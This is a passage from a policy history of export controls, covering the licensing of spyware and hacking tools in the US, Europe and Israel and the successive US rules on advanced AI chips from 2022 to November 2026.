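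5. **What will the customer do with it?** ACE never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorization.

A Boston company with a testing tool that falls under the new entries can therefore sell it without a license to a bank in Shanghai or a retailer in France, but needs a license to sell it to a security consultancy in Shanghai. Read literally, the fifth condition would stop the company from using ACE to sell the tool to French police who planned to break into a suspect's phone, since the suspect would not have authorized this. The rule relies mainly on that condition to separate testing tools from spyware, and the condition depends on intent, as Bratus thought any workable definition would have to.

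The favored customers in the fourth step are largely the ones the bureau had exempted from its encryption limits in 1998.

This time BIS received only 12 comments. Its final rule of May 2022 lengthened the definition of a government customer and rearranged the restrictions, because several commenters had found the double negatives confusing. It also added the condition about unauthorized use to the encryption exception, ENC, because adding encryption to a hacking tool could move it from ACE to ENC and so avoid that condition.

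BIS expected the rule to produce 170 license applications a year nationwide, whereas Google had predicted in 2015 that it alone would need thousands. BIS estimated that about 1,010 shipments of the newly listed items a year would qualify for ACE and 50 would need a license. It put the annual cost of the paperwork at $2,520, based on 84 hours at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and BIS replied that nobody had offered data for a better one. The figure excludes the time companies spend deciding whether they need a license, which is likely to be the main burden of a rule with so many conditions. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) described ACE as so dependent on the facts of each sale that it would be useful only for a narrow set of exports. BIS's estimates imply that ACE would cover most exports of the newly listed items, but they are rough, since BIS did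 not explain how it arrived at the shares of shipments behind them.

### What European licensing did to the spyware trade

The American rule had little direct effect on the best-known spyware companies, which were European or Israeli. European licensing is a better test because it started in 2015.

Italian officials used the new power permissively at first. The economics ministry gave Hacking Team a general license covering dozens of countries, but revoked it in the spring of 2016, and the company then needed individual approval for sales outside the EU. Hacking Team was already in trouble because the 2015 leak had exposed its source code and forced it to ask customers to stop using its product. The revocation may have hastened the company's fall, but the product line survived under a new owner, which took over the business in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In October 2025 the security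 company Kaspersky linked a new Memento spyware program to attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus, and Memento's chief executive confirmed that the program was the company's.

The list entries had a clearer effect in Germany. FinFisher's business had moved to Munich, and in 2017 its spyware turned up on a fake website aimed at supporters of the Turkish opposition. German officials had not approved such a sale. After four organizations filed a criminal complaint in 2019, prosecutors searched offices and homes in 2020, and the FinFisher companies became insolvent in early 2022. In May 2023 the prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a license, under a contract signed in early 2015 and worth about €5 million. They said the managers had disguised the sale by routing it through a Bulgarian company. The case would have been much weaker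 before 2015, because European law did not yet include the spyware entry. Even so, the charges came eight years after the sale, and only after researchers happened to find the fake website and private groups filed a complaint.

A license requirement does not stop a spyware sale that officials approve. In November 2021, for example, the Greek government licensed Intellexa, a group run by the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. The government admitted this a year later.

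A new EU dual-use regulation, in force since September 2021, lets national authorities require a license for unlisted surveillance technology if the customer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters who learn of such a use through their own checks must report it. Extending controls by use addressed the main weakness of a technical list, which a vendor can avoid by redesigning the product. But a broader rule does not help much when the government applying it is unwilling to refuse licenses. Greece issued Intellexa's licenses two months after the regulation took effect, for a product that the older entries already covered. A European Parliament committee that investigated spyware concluded in 2023 that enforcement was weak in several member states, including Greece and Cyprus.

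### Israel and NSO Group

Israel is not a member of Wassenaar, but its law applies the arrangement's lists, and its Defense Ministry licenses sales of spyware. The Israeli company NSO Group therefore had official approval to export its Pegasus spyware. Its customers included Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Hungary, where researchers and journalists found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, activists or opposition figures. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had used approvals to win diplomatic favors. In 2020 a Tel Aviv court rejected a request backed by Amnesty International to cancel NSO's export license.

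In November 2021 Israel cut the number of countries to which companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico were among those dropped. This was probably the largest restriction any government had placed on the trade through licensing. The list of controlled items stayed the same, but pressure on Israel had grown after a group of newspapers published an investigation of Pegasus in July and the United States acted against NSO earlier in November.

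### Entity List, sanctions and lawsuits

In November 2021 BIS added NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, to the Entity List. This restricted what American companies could sell to NSO, but not what NSO could sell to others. It still hurt NSO. The rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on its debts, and in 2022 the American defense contractor L3Harris dropped a plan to buy its technology after the White House objected. NSO had held valid export licenses throughout, so these losses were due to the Entity List and the scandal, not licensing. Because the two came within months of each other, nobody can say how much each contributed.

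BIS added four companies of the Intellexa group to the Entity List in July 2023. The Treasury went further in March 2024 and imposed financial sanctions on Dilian, an associate and five companies, freezing their American assets and barring Americans from dealing with them. President Biden also ordered federal agencies in 2023 not to use commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had used for repression. The order mattered because American agencies are among the customers spyware vendors most want.

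NSO also faced pressure from private lawsuits. In May 2025 a California jury ordered it to pay WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages for hacking some 1,400 users. The judge cut this to $4 million in October but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. That month NSO confirmed that American investors had bought it. NSO's listing had closed off much of its American business, and the new owners had an obvious interest in regaining that business.

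The US government has also considered basing more controls on who the customer is. In July 2020 BIS asked for comments on *Advanced Surveillance Systems and Other Items of Human Rights Concern* (2020), and in July 2024 it proposed new controls on exports to foreign military, intelligence and police users. A coalition that included Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2024) broadly supported that approach, which resembles what Anderson and the five groups requested in 2015.

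### Vendors that move

Spyware companies can respond to strict licensing by moving to another country. Dilian's business is the clearest case. After Cypriot police investigated his surveillance van in 2019, he shifted operations to Greece, and the group also had companies in Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. In September 2024, researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a study of 49 vendors and their investors, suppliers and owners, a total of 435 entities in 42 countries. They found that vendors often changed their names and set up subsidiaries abroad, and identified jurisdiction hopping as one of the market's main patterns. The study relied on public records, so it probably missed the most secretive companies. The researchers also could not determine how many firms moved to escape export rules and how many moved for taxes, staff or customers.

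A 2025 follow-up found that the United States had become home to more investors in the sample than any other country. Israeli newspapers have reported that some Israeli spyware specialists moved to Spain and elsewhere after the 2021 restrictions. If the reports are right, part of the effect of Israel's tighter licensing was to move business abroad.

Sanctions didn't stop Intellexa either. The security company Recorded Future saw the servers that support Predator become inactive after public reports and the March 2024 sanctions, but found new ones within months. In December 2025 Google reported that the group was still buying or developing exploits for previously unknown flaws. Later that month the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to it. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian and three others over the use of Predator in Greece, on charges concerning illegal surveillance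 rather than exports.

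## AI chip controls, October 2022 to December 2024

Unlike spyware vendors, companies that make advanced chips can't easily respond to licensing by moving to another country, because they depend on factories, machines and suppliers that exist in only a few places.

### Why AI chips became the target

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so developers can split it among thousands of chips that run for weeks. A model's code can cross a border over the internet and its engineers can change jobs, but companies have to manufacture and ship the chips.

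Few companies can design or make advanced AI chips. In 2022 the California company Nvidia designed most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. TSMC bought its machines mainly from a few American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. One of them, the Dutch company ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Chip designers mostly use American software. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that because American companies dominate design software and much of the equipment, the US government could also restrict what companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan sold to China.

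Goodman and colleagues judged in 1995 that a type of computer became hard to track once its maker had sold between 200 and a few thousand units. Nvidia sells far more AI chips than that, so BIS was relying on the small number of producers rather than on tracking each chip.

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the policy as a "high fence" around a "small yard," meaning strict limits on a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. He also said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large a lead as possible." A government that wants a fixed lead can allow exports of more powerful products as technology improves, as presidents did with computers in the 1990s. Seeking the largest possible lead is hard to reconcile with a small yard because it gives the government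 no obvious point at which to stop tightening.

BIS justified the first rule, published in the Federal Register in October 2022, by saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips that China can make itself. BIS agreed that this was true of some weapons, but replied that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers that help design them, need advanced chips.

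The rule nevertheless covered every buyer in China, including companies that wanted chips for shopping sites and chatbots. BIS argued that the Chinese government was deliberately merging civilian and military research, so exporters could not easily tell where a chip would end up. This is one of the three reasons Lind and Mastanduno give for the growth of CoCom's list, and it shaped the chip rule from the start.

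### October 2022: speed and connections

The new list entry, 3A090, covered a chip only if it met two conditions:

- **Speed.** Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation came to 4,800 or more.
- **Transfer rate.** It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory.

BIS included the second condition because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and a fast chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting. For this reason, Nvidia advertised a system that could link up to 256 of its H100 chips. Both limits were close to the figures for Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, which scored 4,992 and had links of 600 gigabytes a second.

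Exporting such a chip to China now required a license, and BIS would presume that it should refuse. The rule had four other main parts:

- It controlled some of the equipment for making advanced chips, and supplies for any Chinese factory making processors at about the 16-nanometer level or below, or advanced memory chips.
- It required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a license before helping such factories, even with foreign goods that American rules did not otherwise cover.
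- It created two foreign direct product rules, for advanced chips and for supercomputers, so that the limits also applied to chips TSMC made in Taiwan.
- It widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations that were already on the Entity List, four of them linked to supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work.

BIS treated allied companies more leniently. It said it would review applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries. It gave Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, which make much of their memory in China, one-year permissions to keep importing equipment, and made these indefinite a year later. BIS would have refused a Chinese-owned factory with the same machines, so the difference came from alliance politics rather than the technology.

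### The A800 and the H800

The government had already told Nvidia by letter in August 2022 that it would need licenses to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the letter also covered future chips that at least roughly matched the A100 in both speed and connections to other chips. Under those terms, Nvidia could sell a chip of any speed without a license if its connections were slow enough.

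Nvidia confirmed that the A800, a version of the A100 for China, went into production in the third quarter of 2022 (TweakTown, *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*). Sales began in November, with the connection speed cut from 600 gigabytes a second to 400 (Data Center Dynamics, *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*). In 2023 Nvidia also cut the H100's connection speed to make the H800, which Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were soon using. A spokesperson correctly told reporters that the 800 series was "fully compliant with export control regulations" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China*).

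The server maker Lenovo sold both chips. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs* lists only two differences between them, the connection speed and the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but little for AI. Lenovo lists the H800's links at 400 gigabytes a second, higher than the roughly 300 given in early press reports. The card also exchanges 128 gigabytes a second with the rest of the server, which brings the total to 528, under the limit of 600.

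Lenovo lists the H800's speed as 3,026 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a rate that applies when the chip skips calculations involving zeros. Nvidia calls this sparsity and doubles the advertised rate for it. BIS counts only the rate without skipping, which is 1,513 trillion. The chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS adopted a year later, is therefore 1,513 × 8 = 12,104.

The H800 was therefore two and a half times as fast as the limit but still legal to sell, because BIS restricted only chips that exceeded both limits. The table compares it with the A100, the H100 and the H20, a later chip for China. The figures for the A100 and the silicon areas are Nvidia's, and those for the H20 come from press and analyst reports. The H100 and H800 figures are for the plug-in cards. The H100 for large servers is faster, with a TPP of about 15,800.

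| | A100 | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | 312 | 756.5 | 756.5 | 148 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 12,104 | 12,104 | 2,368 |
| Silicon area (square millimeters) | 826 | 814 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Total transfer rate (gigabytes a second) | 664 | 728 | 528 | 1,028 |
| License needed for China, October 2022 rule | Yes | Yes | No | No |
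| License needed for China, October 2023 rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### October 2023: the transfer limit goes

BIS concluded that chips like the H800 could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had banned. In October 2023 it removed the transfer limit, so any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800, needed a license. The rule was due to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 officials told Nvidia that the main limit applied to the company immediately.

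The change from the old speed measure to TPP was mostly a clarification. Exporters had complained that there was no agreed definition of an operation, so BIS based the new measure on multiply-and-add steps, which make up most of the work in training.

The limit on performance density (TPP per square millimeter of advanced silicon) was new. BIS could have stopped buyers from combining slower chips by lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 for all chips, but according to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, this would have caught gaming cards and discontinued data-center chips that officials did not want to control. Density separates those chips from the ones officials did want to control, because a newer design on a better manufacturing process fits more computing into each square millimeter. The strict limits, a TPP of 4,800 or a density of 5.92 in a chip with a TPP of at least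 1,600, are again just below the A100's figures.

Chips under paragraph b of the entry fell into a band below the strict limits. These were data-center chips with either of two combinations:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A seller could send these chips to China under a new license exception if it first notified BIS and waited 25 days for objections. The exception also covered the fastest gaming cards, and slower gaming cards were not controlled. Nvidia's top card, the RTX 4090, needed the notification, so the company soon released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. BIS had asked for comments on how to avoid covering chips that were no use for training large models, which suggests that it left out the slower gaming cards to limit the cost to industry.

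BIS made the other additions in response to evasion, or the fear of it. Press reports had described Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad, so BIS extended the license requirement to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It would normally approve sales to customers there if they had no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS also required a license for sales anywhere in the world if the seller knew that the buyer's parent company was in China or another arms-embargoed country. CSET notes that BIS had never before used the location of a customer's headquarters as the basis for an anti-circumvention control.

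In CSET's examples, BIS would probably deny a license to ship an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, approve one for a French cloud company in the same country, and decide case by case for a Tencent subsidiary in Germany. These rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting H100s from American or French cloud providers. BIS knew about this gap and asked cloud companies to comment on it.

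Chinese chip designers could also have sent their own designs to TSMC. The 2022 rule already required a license to send such design files out of China, but a factory can't work out a chip's TPP from the files and has to rely largely on what the customer tells it. BIS therefore told factories to investigate any design that would use high-bandwidth memory and have more than 50 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H800.

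Forty-three commenters responded to the 2022 rule, and one called it so complex that only a small group of experts could understand it. BIS disagreed but said it would simplify the text. The chip entry became simpler to apply, but the regulations around it got longer because BIS added another license exception, new country groups and five new warning signs for exporters to watch for.

### The H20

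Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, reached customers in 2024. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400, where the first combination in paragraph b begins. The second combination begins at 1,600, so the chip's density also had to be below 3.2. At this speed, that requires more than 740 square millimeters of advanced silicon (2,368 ÷ 3.2), close to the largest chip that factories can print in one piece. Nvidia used the H100's silicon, which measures 814 square millimeters, and disabled most of its computing power. The density rule thus made the H20 expensive for its speed, because each one took as much of TSMC's capacity as an H100.

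The H20 was much worse than the H100 for training, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2023 that it would run finished large language models more than 20 percent faster. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H800 card in Lenovo's guide reads 2 trillion bytes a second, so it can read those weights about 28 times a second. The H20 reportedly read 4 trillion bytes a second, enough to read them about 57 times. For a single user, memory speed sets the limit on both chips, and the processor is mostly idle. Operators serve many users at once to keep the processor busier, so the H20's real advantage is smaller than this twofold difference suggests.

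The 2023 rule restricted the H800 by measuring only computing, through TPP and performance density. Neither measure counts memory, and BIS had removed the limit on transfer speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 strong memory performance and faster connections than the H800 had.

### Japan and the Netherlands

The 2022 equipment controls put American toolmakers at a disadvantage against competitors in Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments had not yet agreed to them. The United States reached an understanding with both governments in January 2023. Japan began controlling exports of 23 more kinds of chip-making equipment on July 23, without naming China as the target. The Dutch government had never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and from September 1 it also required licenses for some of the next-best ones. China accounted for 29 percent of ASML's sales in 2023, according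 to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. The months between the agreement and the rules gave Chinese factories time to order ahead.

Dutch and Japanese controls only partly matched the American ones. In October 2023 BIS applied its own rules to two older models of ASML lithography machine bound for advanced Chinese factories, and the Dutch government took over licensing them in September 2024. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan copied the American limits on AI chips, but this mattered less because Nvidia was American and TSMC needed American tools.

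### December 2024: memory and foreign equipment

On December 2, 2024, seven weeks before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its third large set of chip rules. One of them, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), restricted high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips and placing the stack next to the processor. It did not change the TPP or density limits.

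BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory because processors had become so fast that memory often limited their performance, and Chinese designers of AI chips relied on imported memory stacks. It set the limit at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which every stack then in production exceeded. After its experience with processors, BIS based the limit on density from the start so that buyers could not get around it by using more, smaller stacks.

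The limit applied only to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer packaged the memory with a processor, the chip fell under the older limits on TPP and density. Huawei could no longer buy the stacks without a license, but its Chinese customers could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory. BIS said the existing controls on finished chips were sufficient, though the H20 had been built to fall outside them. The US did not require a license for the H20 until April 2025.

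BIS also controlled 24 more types of chip-making equipment and three types of software, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). A companion rule added 140 organizations to the Entity List. Some of the changes closed gaps that The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) traces to the two earlier rules, and several of them answered particular ways of getting around those rules:

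- **Denser memory.** The 2022 rule had defined advanced memory chips by the spacing of their circuits, and factories could pack in much more memory without reducing the spacing. BIS now used the size of each memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimeter.
- **Connected buildings.** A factory could claim that equipment was for an older production line in one building while it made advanced chips next door. BIS told exporters to treat physically connected buildings as one factory unless they could show otherwise.
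- **Successor companies.** If a new customer had the same senior engineers as a listed company, or ordered a part designed for one, exporters had to find out why before selling.

### How far the rules reached abroad

The most ambitious part of the December package extended American controls on foreign-made equipment. Earlier versions of the foreign direct product rule mostly depended on whether a factory had used American technology or machines to make a product. Two new versions also covered chip-making machines that contained a chip made with American tools. BIS had reviewed supply chains and found American tools in so many chip factories that exporters should presume any chip qualified. A South Korean company selling an etching machine with a Taiwanese control chip could therefore need an American license. One version applied to advanced equipment going to China, and the other to a wider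 range of equipment going to 16 listed organizations.

BIS then exempted most equipment shipped from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. Its legal reason was that these governments belonged to the international export control groups and could restrict the equipment themselves. South Korea belongs to those groups too, so politics probably influenced the list more than this legal reason did. The Japanese and Dutch governments had already accepted many of the American limits, and their companies made equipment that Washington could not easily replace. Lind and Mastanduno describe such rules as a modified form of the extraterritorial pressure that caused crises in CoCom. In 1982 European governments told their companies to defy American sanctions over Poland. BIS largely avoided a similar confrontation in 2024 by letting the most important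 allies write their own rules.

Bargaining with allies over the equipment rule gave Chinese buyers about four months in 2024 to stock up before it was issued. Reuters described plans for the rule in July, and in August it reported that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory from Samsung. BIS had defended the sudden release of its 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would let Chinese buyers acquire important machines and stockpile parts.

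## AI chip controls, January 2025 to December 2026

In its last week, the Biden administration issued two more chip rules. One limited how many AI chips most countries could buy, and the other told chip factories to assume that an unfamiliar customer's advanced design was controlled. The Trump administration dropped the purchase limits and kept the factory rule. It then banned a chip made for China, allowed it again and approved sales of a much faster one. Presidents had loosened the computer controls of the 1990s by raising the performance threshold. In this period the 4,800 TPP threshold stayed the same, and officials worked mostly by letter, by announcement and by changing how they reviewed licenses.

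### The AI Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies were getting restricted chips through third countries, and cloud companies were planning very large data centers in places like the Persian Gulf. The Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, was meant to deal with both. It began with what Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes as a new worldwide license requirement for the fastest chips. Exceptions and review policies then sorted countries into three groups, which the press called tiers:

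- **The United States and 18 allies**, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy almost freely.
- **China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau.** BIS would presume that it should refuse.
- **Everyone else**, more than a hundred countries, among them India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. Each had a national cap.

The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer (about 1,700 H100s) needed no license and did not count toward the cap. A large cloud company from the first group could get a standing approval to build data centers in the third, but it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing in the first group and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. A company with the equivalent of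 a million H100s could therefore put at most 70,000 in India. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States. The rule also placed the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list.

The case for caps was decent. Inspectors can't follow every server, but a country that imports 50,000 chips can't pass on more than that. The AI company Anthropic asked the new administration to keep the system and lower the amount that buyers could order without a license. Nvidia replied that American companies should compete instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling.

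Nearly all other companies that sold or rented out chips opposed the rule. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle argued that it would push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. Microsoft wanted friendly countries moved out of the middle group because their governments would not want to depend on a supplier that ranked them second. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted in its formal comments that export controls were an important tool, but had complained in January that the government was rushing out such a large change without consulting the industry. The European Commission objected because the rule put ten EU members in the first group and the other seventeen in the middle one.

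BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. President Trump was in the Gulf that week announcing AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and his officials preferred to bargain with governments one at a time. They promised a replacement, but none appeared for eighteen months. Morrison Foerster points out that this left companies unsure about the parts of the rule that had merely restated older guidance.

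### The foundry rule

The second January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), drew less attention. Factories had been relying largely on their customers' word. In 2024, researchers found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI product, although Huawei was on the Entity List and could not order from TSMC directly.

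The new rule reversed the burden. If a factory makes a chip at about the 16-nanometer level or below, it must presume that the chip is a data-center chip covered by paragraph a of the entry and needs a license. There were three main ways to overcome the presumption:

1. BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as a trusted one, mainly by being based in a friendly country.
2. The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
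3. A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the count.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors. The transistor count applies to the finished package because a designer can join several small pieces of silicon into one large processor, and their manufacturer might never see the finished processor.

BIS said it wrote the rule because the public had asked for clearer procedures, which is believable, since a presumption with defined ways to overcome it lets a factory know which checks are enough. The rule also placed little burden on American chip designers, most of whom qualified as trusted. Those are probably the main reasons it survived the change of administration while the Diffusion Rule did not.

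### The H20, banned and released

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed. The 2023 limits covered neither. The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers could use H20s in a supercomputer. BIS could have written a memory limit into the chip entry, as it had done for separate memory stacks in December 2024, but a letter was faster and easier to withdraw. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

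Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly campaigned against the ban. He called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent under them, giving Chinese rivals the money and customers to improve. On July 14, a few days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted.

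Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two explanations for the change. He said the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology while keeping the best chips back, and that the H20 had been part of a trade deal in which China resumed shipping rare-earth magnets. The first explanation implies that Washington should keep selling regardless of what China does, while the second implies that the strictness of the control depends on what China can offer at the time.

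In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in return for export licenses. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for a license application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that a share of the revenue would give the government a reason to approve sales. Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the deal into effect.

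Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s from August through October, partly because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying them. Fifteen percent of that is about $7.5 million.

### The affiliates rule

On September 30, 2025, BIS tried to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. Its new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a supplier and another owned 25 percent, the supplier was covered, though neither controlled it. Exporters would have had to trace their customers' ownership, which is hard in China, but BIS would no longer have had to find and list each subsidiary.

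The rule was in force for less than six weeks. On October 9 China announced wide controls on rare earths. They covered some foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of rare earths, a provision that closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30, and each side agreed to suspend its new controls for a year.

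The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the American suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as part of the truce, and China's actions around that time suggest the same. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026), Beijing extended its own relief for 11 American companies on November 10 to carry out a September agreement between negotiators. Two weeks later, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026), Beijing kept its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended until January 27.

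The United States suspended the affiliates rule because China could threaten American factories with shortages. Exporters disliked the work the rule created, but nobody in this exchange argued that it was technically flawed. The Soviet Union never had comparable leverage over American industry, so CoCom's history provides little evidence of how a control fares when its target can retaliate this effectively.

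### The H200 and its conditions

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and faster memory. Its TPP of about 15,800 is more than six times the H20's and more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, with a TPP of roughly 40,000, were well above the limit. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more stayed on the control list and still needed a license, but a second threshold more than four times as high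 now determined which chips China could hope to buy.

The rule set several conditions:

- The chip had to be on sale in the United States already.
- The seller had to certify that American buyers had enough supply, and that making chips for China would not take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received of the same product.
- The Chinese buyer needed security procedures, including checks on who used the chips remotely.
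- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China.

The last condition also gave the government a way to collect its share. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so sending them to an American laboratory turned them into imports. Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on such chips the day after BIS released the rule. An import tariff doesn't conflict with the bans on export taxes and license fees, at least not as obviously as the 15 percent deal had.

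Supporters of the sales, including Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, argued that the H200 was a generation old and that every one sold took business from Huawei. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, draws on history to argue that strict American controls have repeatedly created competitors to the United States. He writes that when the United States stopped China from launching satellites with American parts, European manufacturers developed their own parts and advertised them as free of American export rules. Turkey, he adds, built a drone industry that now exports after the United States refused to sell it drones.

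Lewis's satellite example is a good one, but he also writes that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the encryption limits ended, and the evidence for that is mostly Brokat and a few other security firms. Drones are also much easier to make than AI chips. His argument would be stronger if countries had reason to make their own advanced chips only when they couldn't import them, but Beijing was subsidizing a domestic industry long before the October 2022 controls.

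Critics of the sales argued that the H200 was better than anything China could make in quantity. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticized the switching between policies more than either policy itself. It found Washington's position too erratic to follow for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, which have to plan their own industries around American rules.

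Amazon and Microsoft broke with Nvidia by backing the Gain AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed in 2025. The act would have made chip makers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Both companies had opposed limits on where they could build data centers, but Chinese companies were competing with them for the same chips. Nvidia said that its Chinese sales took nothing away from American customers. Congress left the act out of its annual defense bill in December 2025, after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The supply conditions in the H200 rule gave the act's supporters part of what they had wanted.

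The conditions have mattered less than expected. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect nothing from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

While US officials loosened limits on Nvidia's shipments to China, Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries. Officials had considered limits on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand as early as July 2025, according to Bloomberg, but did not issue them. By August 2026 a wider draft rule was circulating. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called it a cut-down version of the Diffusion Rule.

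The Commerce Department was under pressure by then. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested on November 12 that issuing the rule could help the department answer its critics. Huang had just resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. He was back in the job by November 23. BIS attributed the rule that came out on November 16 to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

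The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has four parts.

Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A subsidiary is treated as based where its ultimate parent is based. BIS reviews applications case by case.

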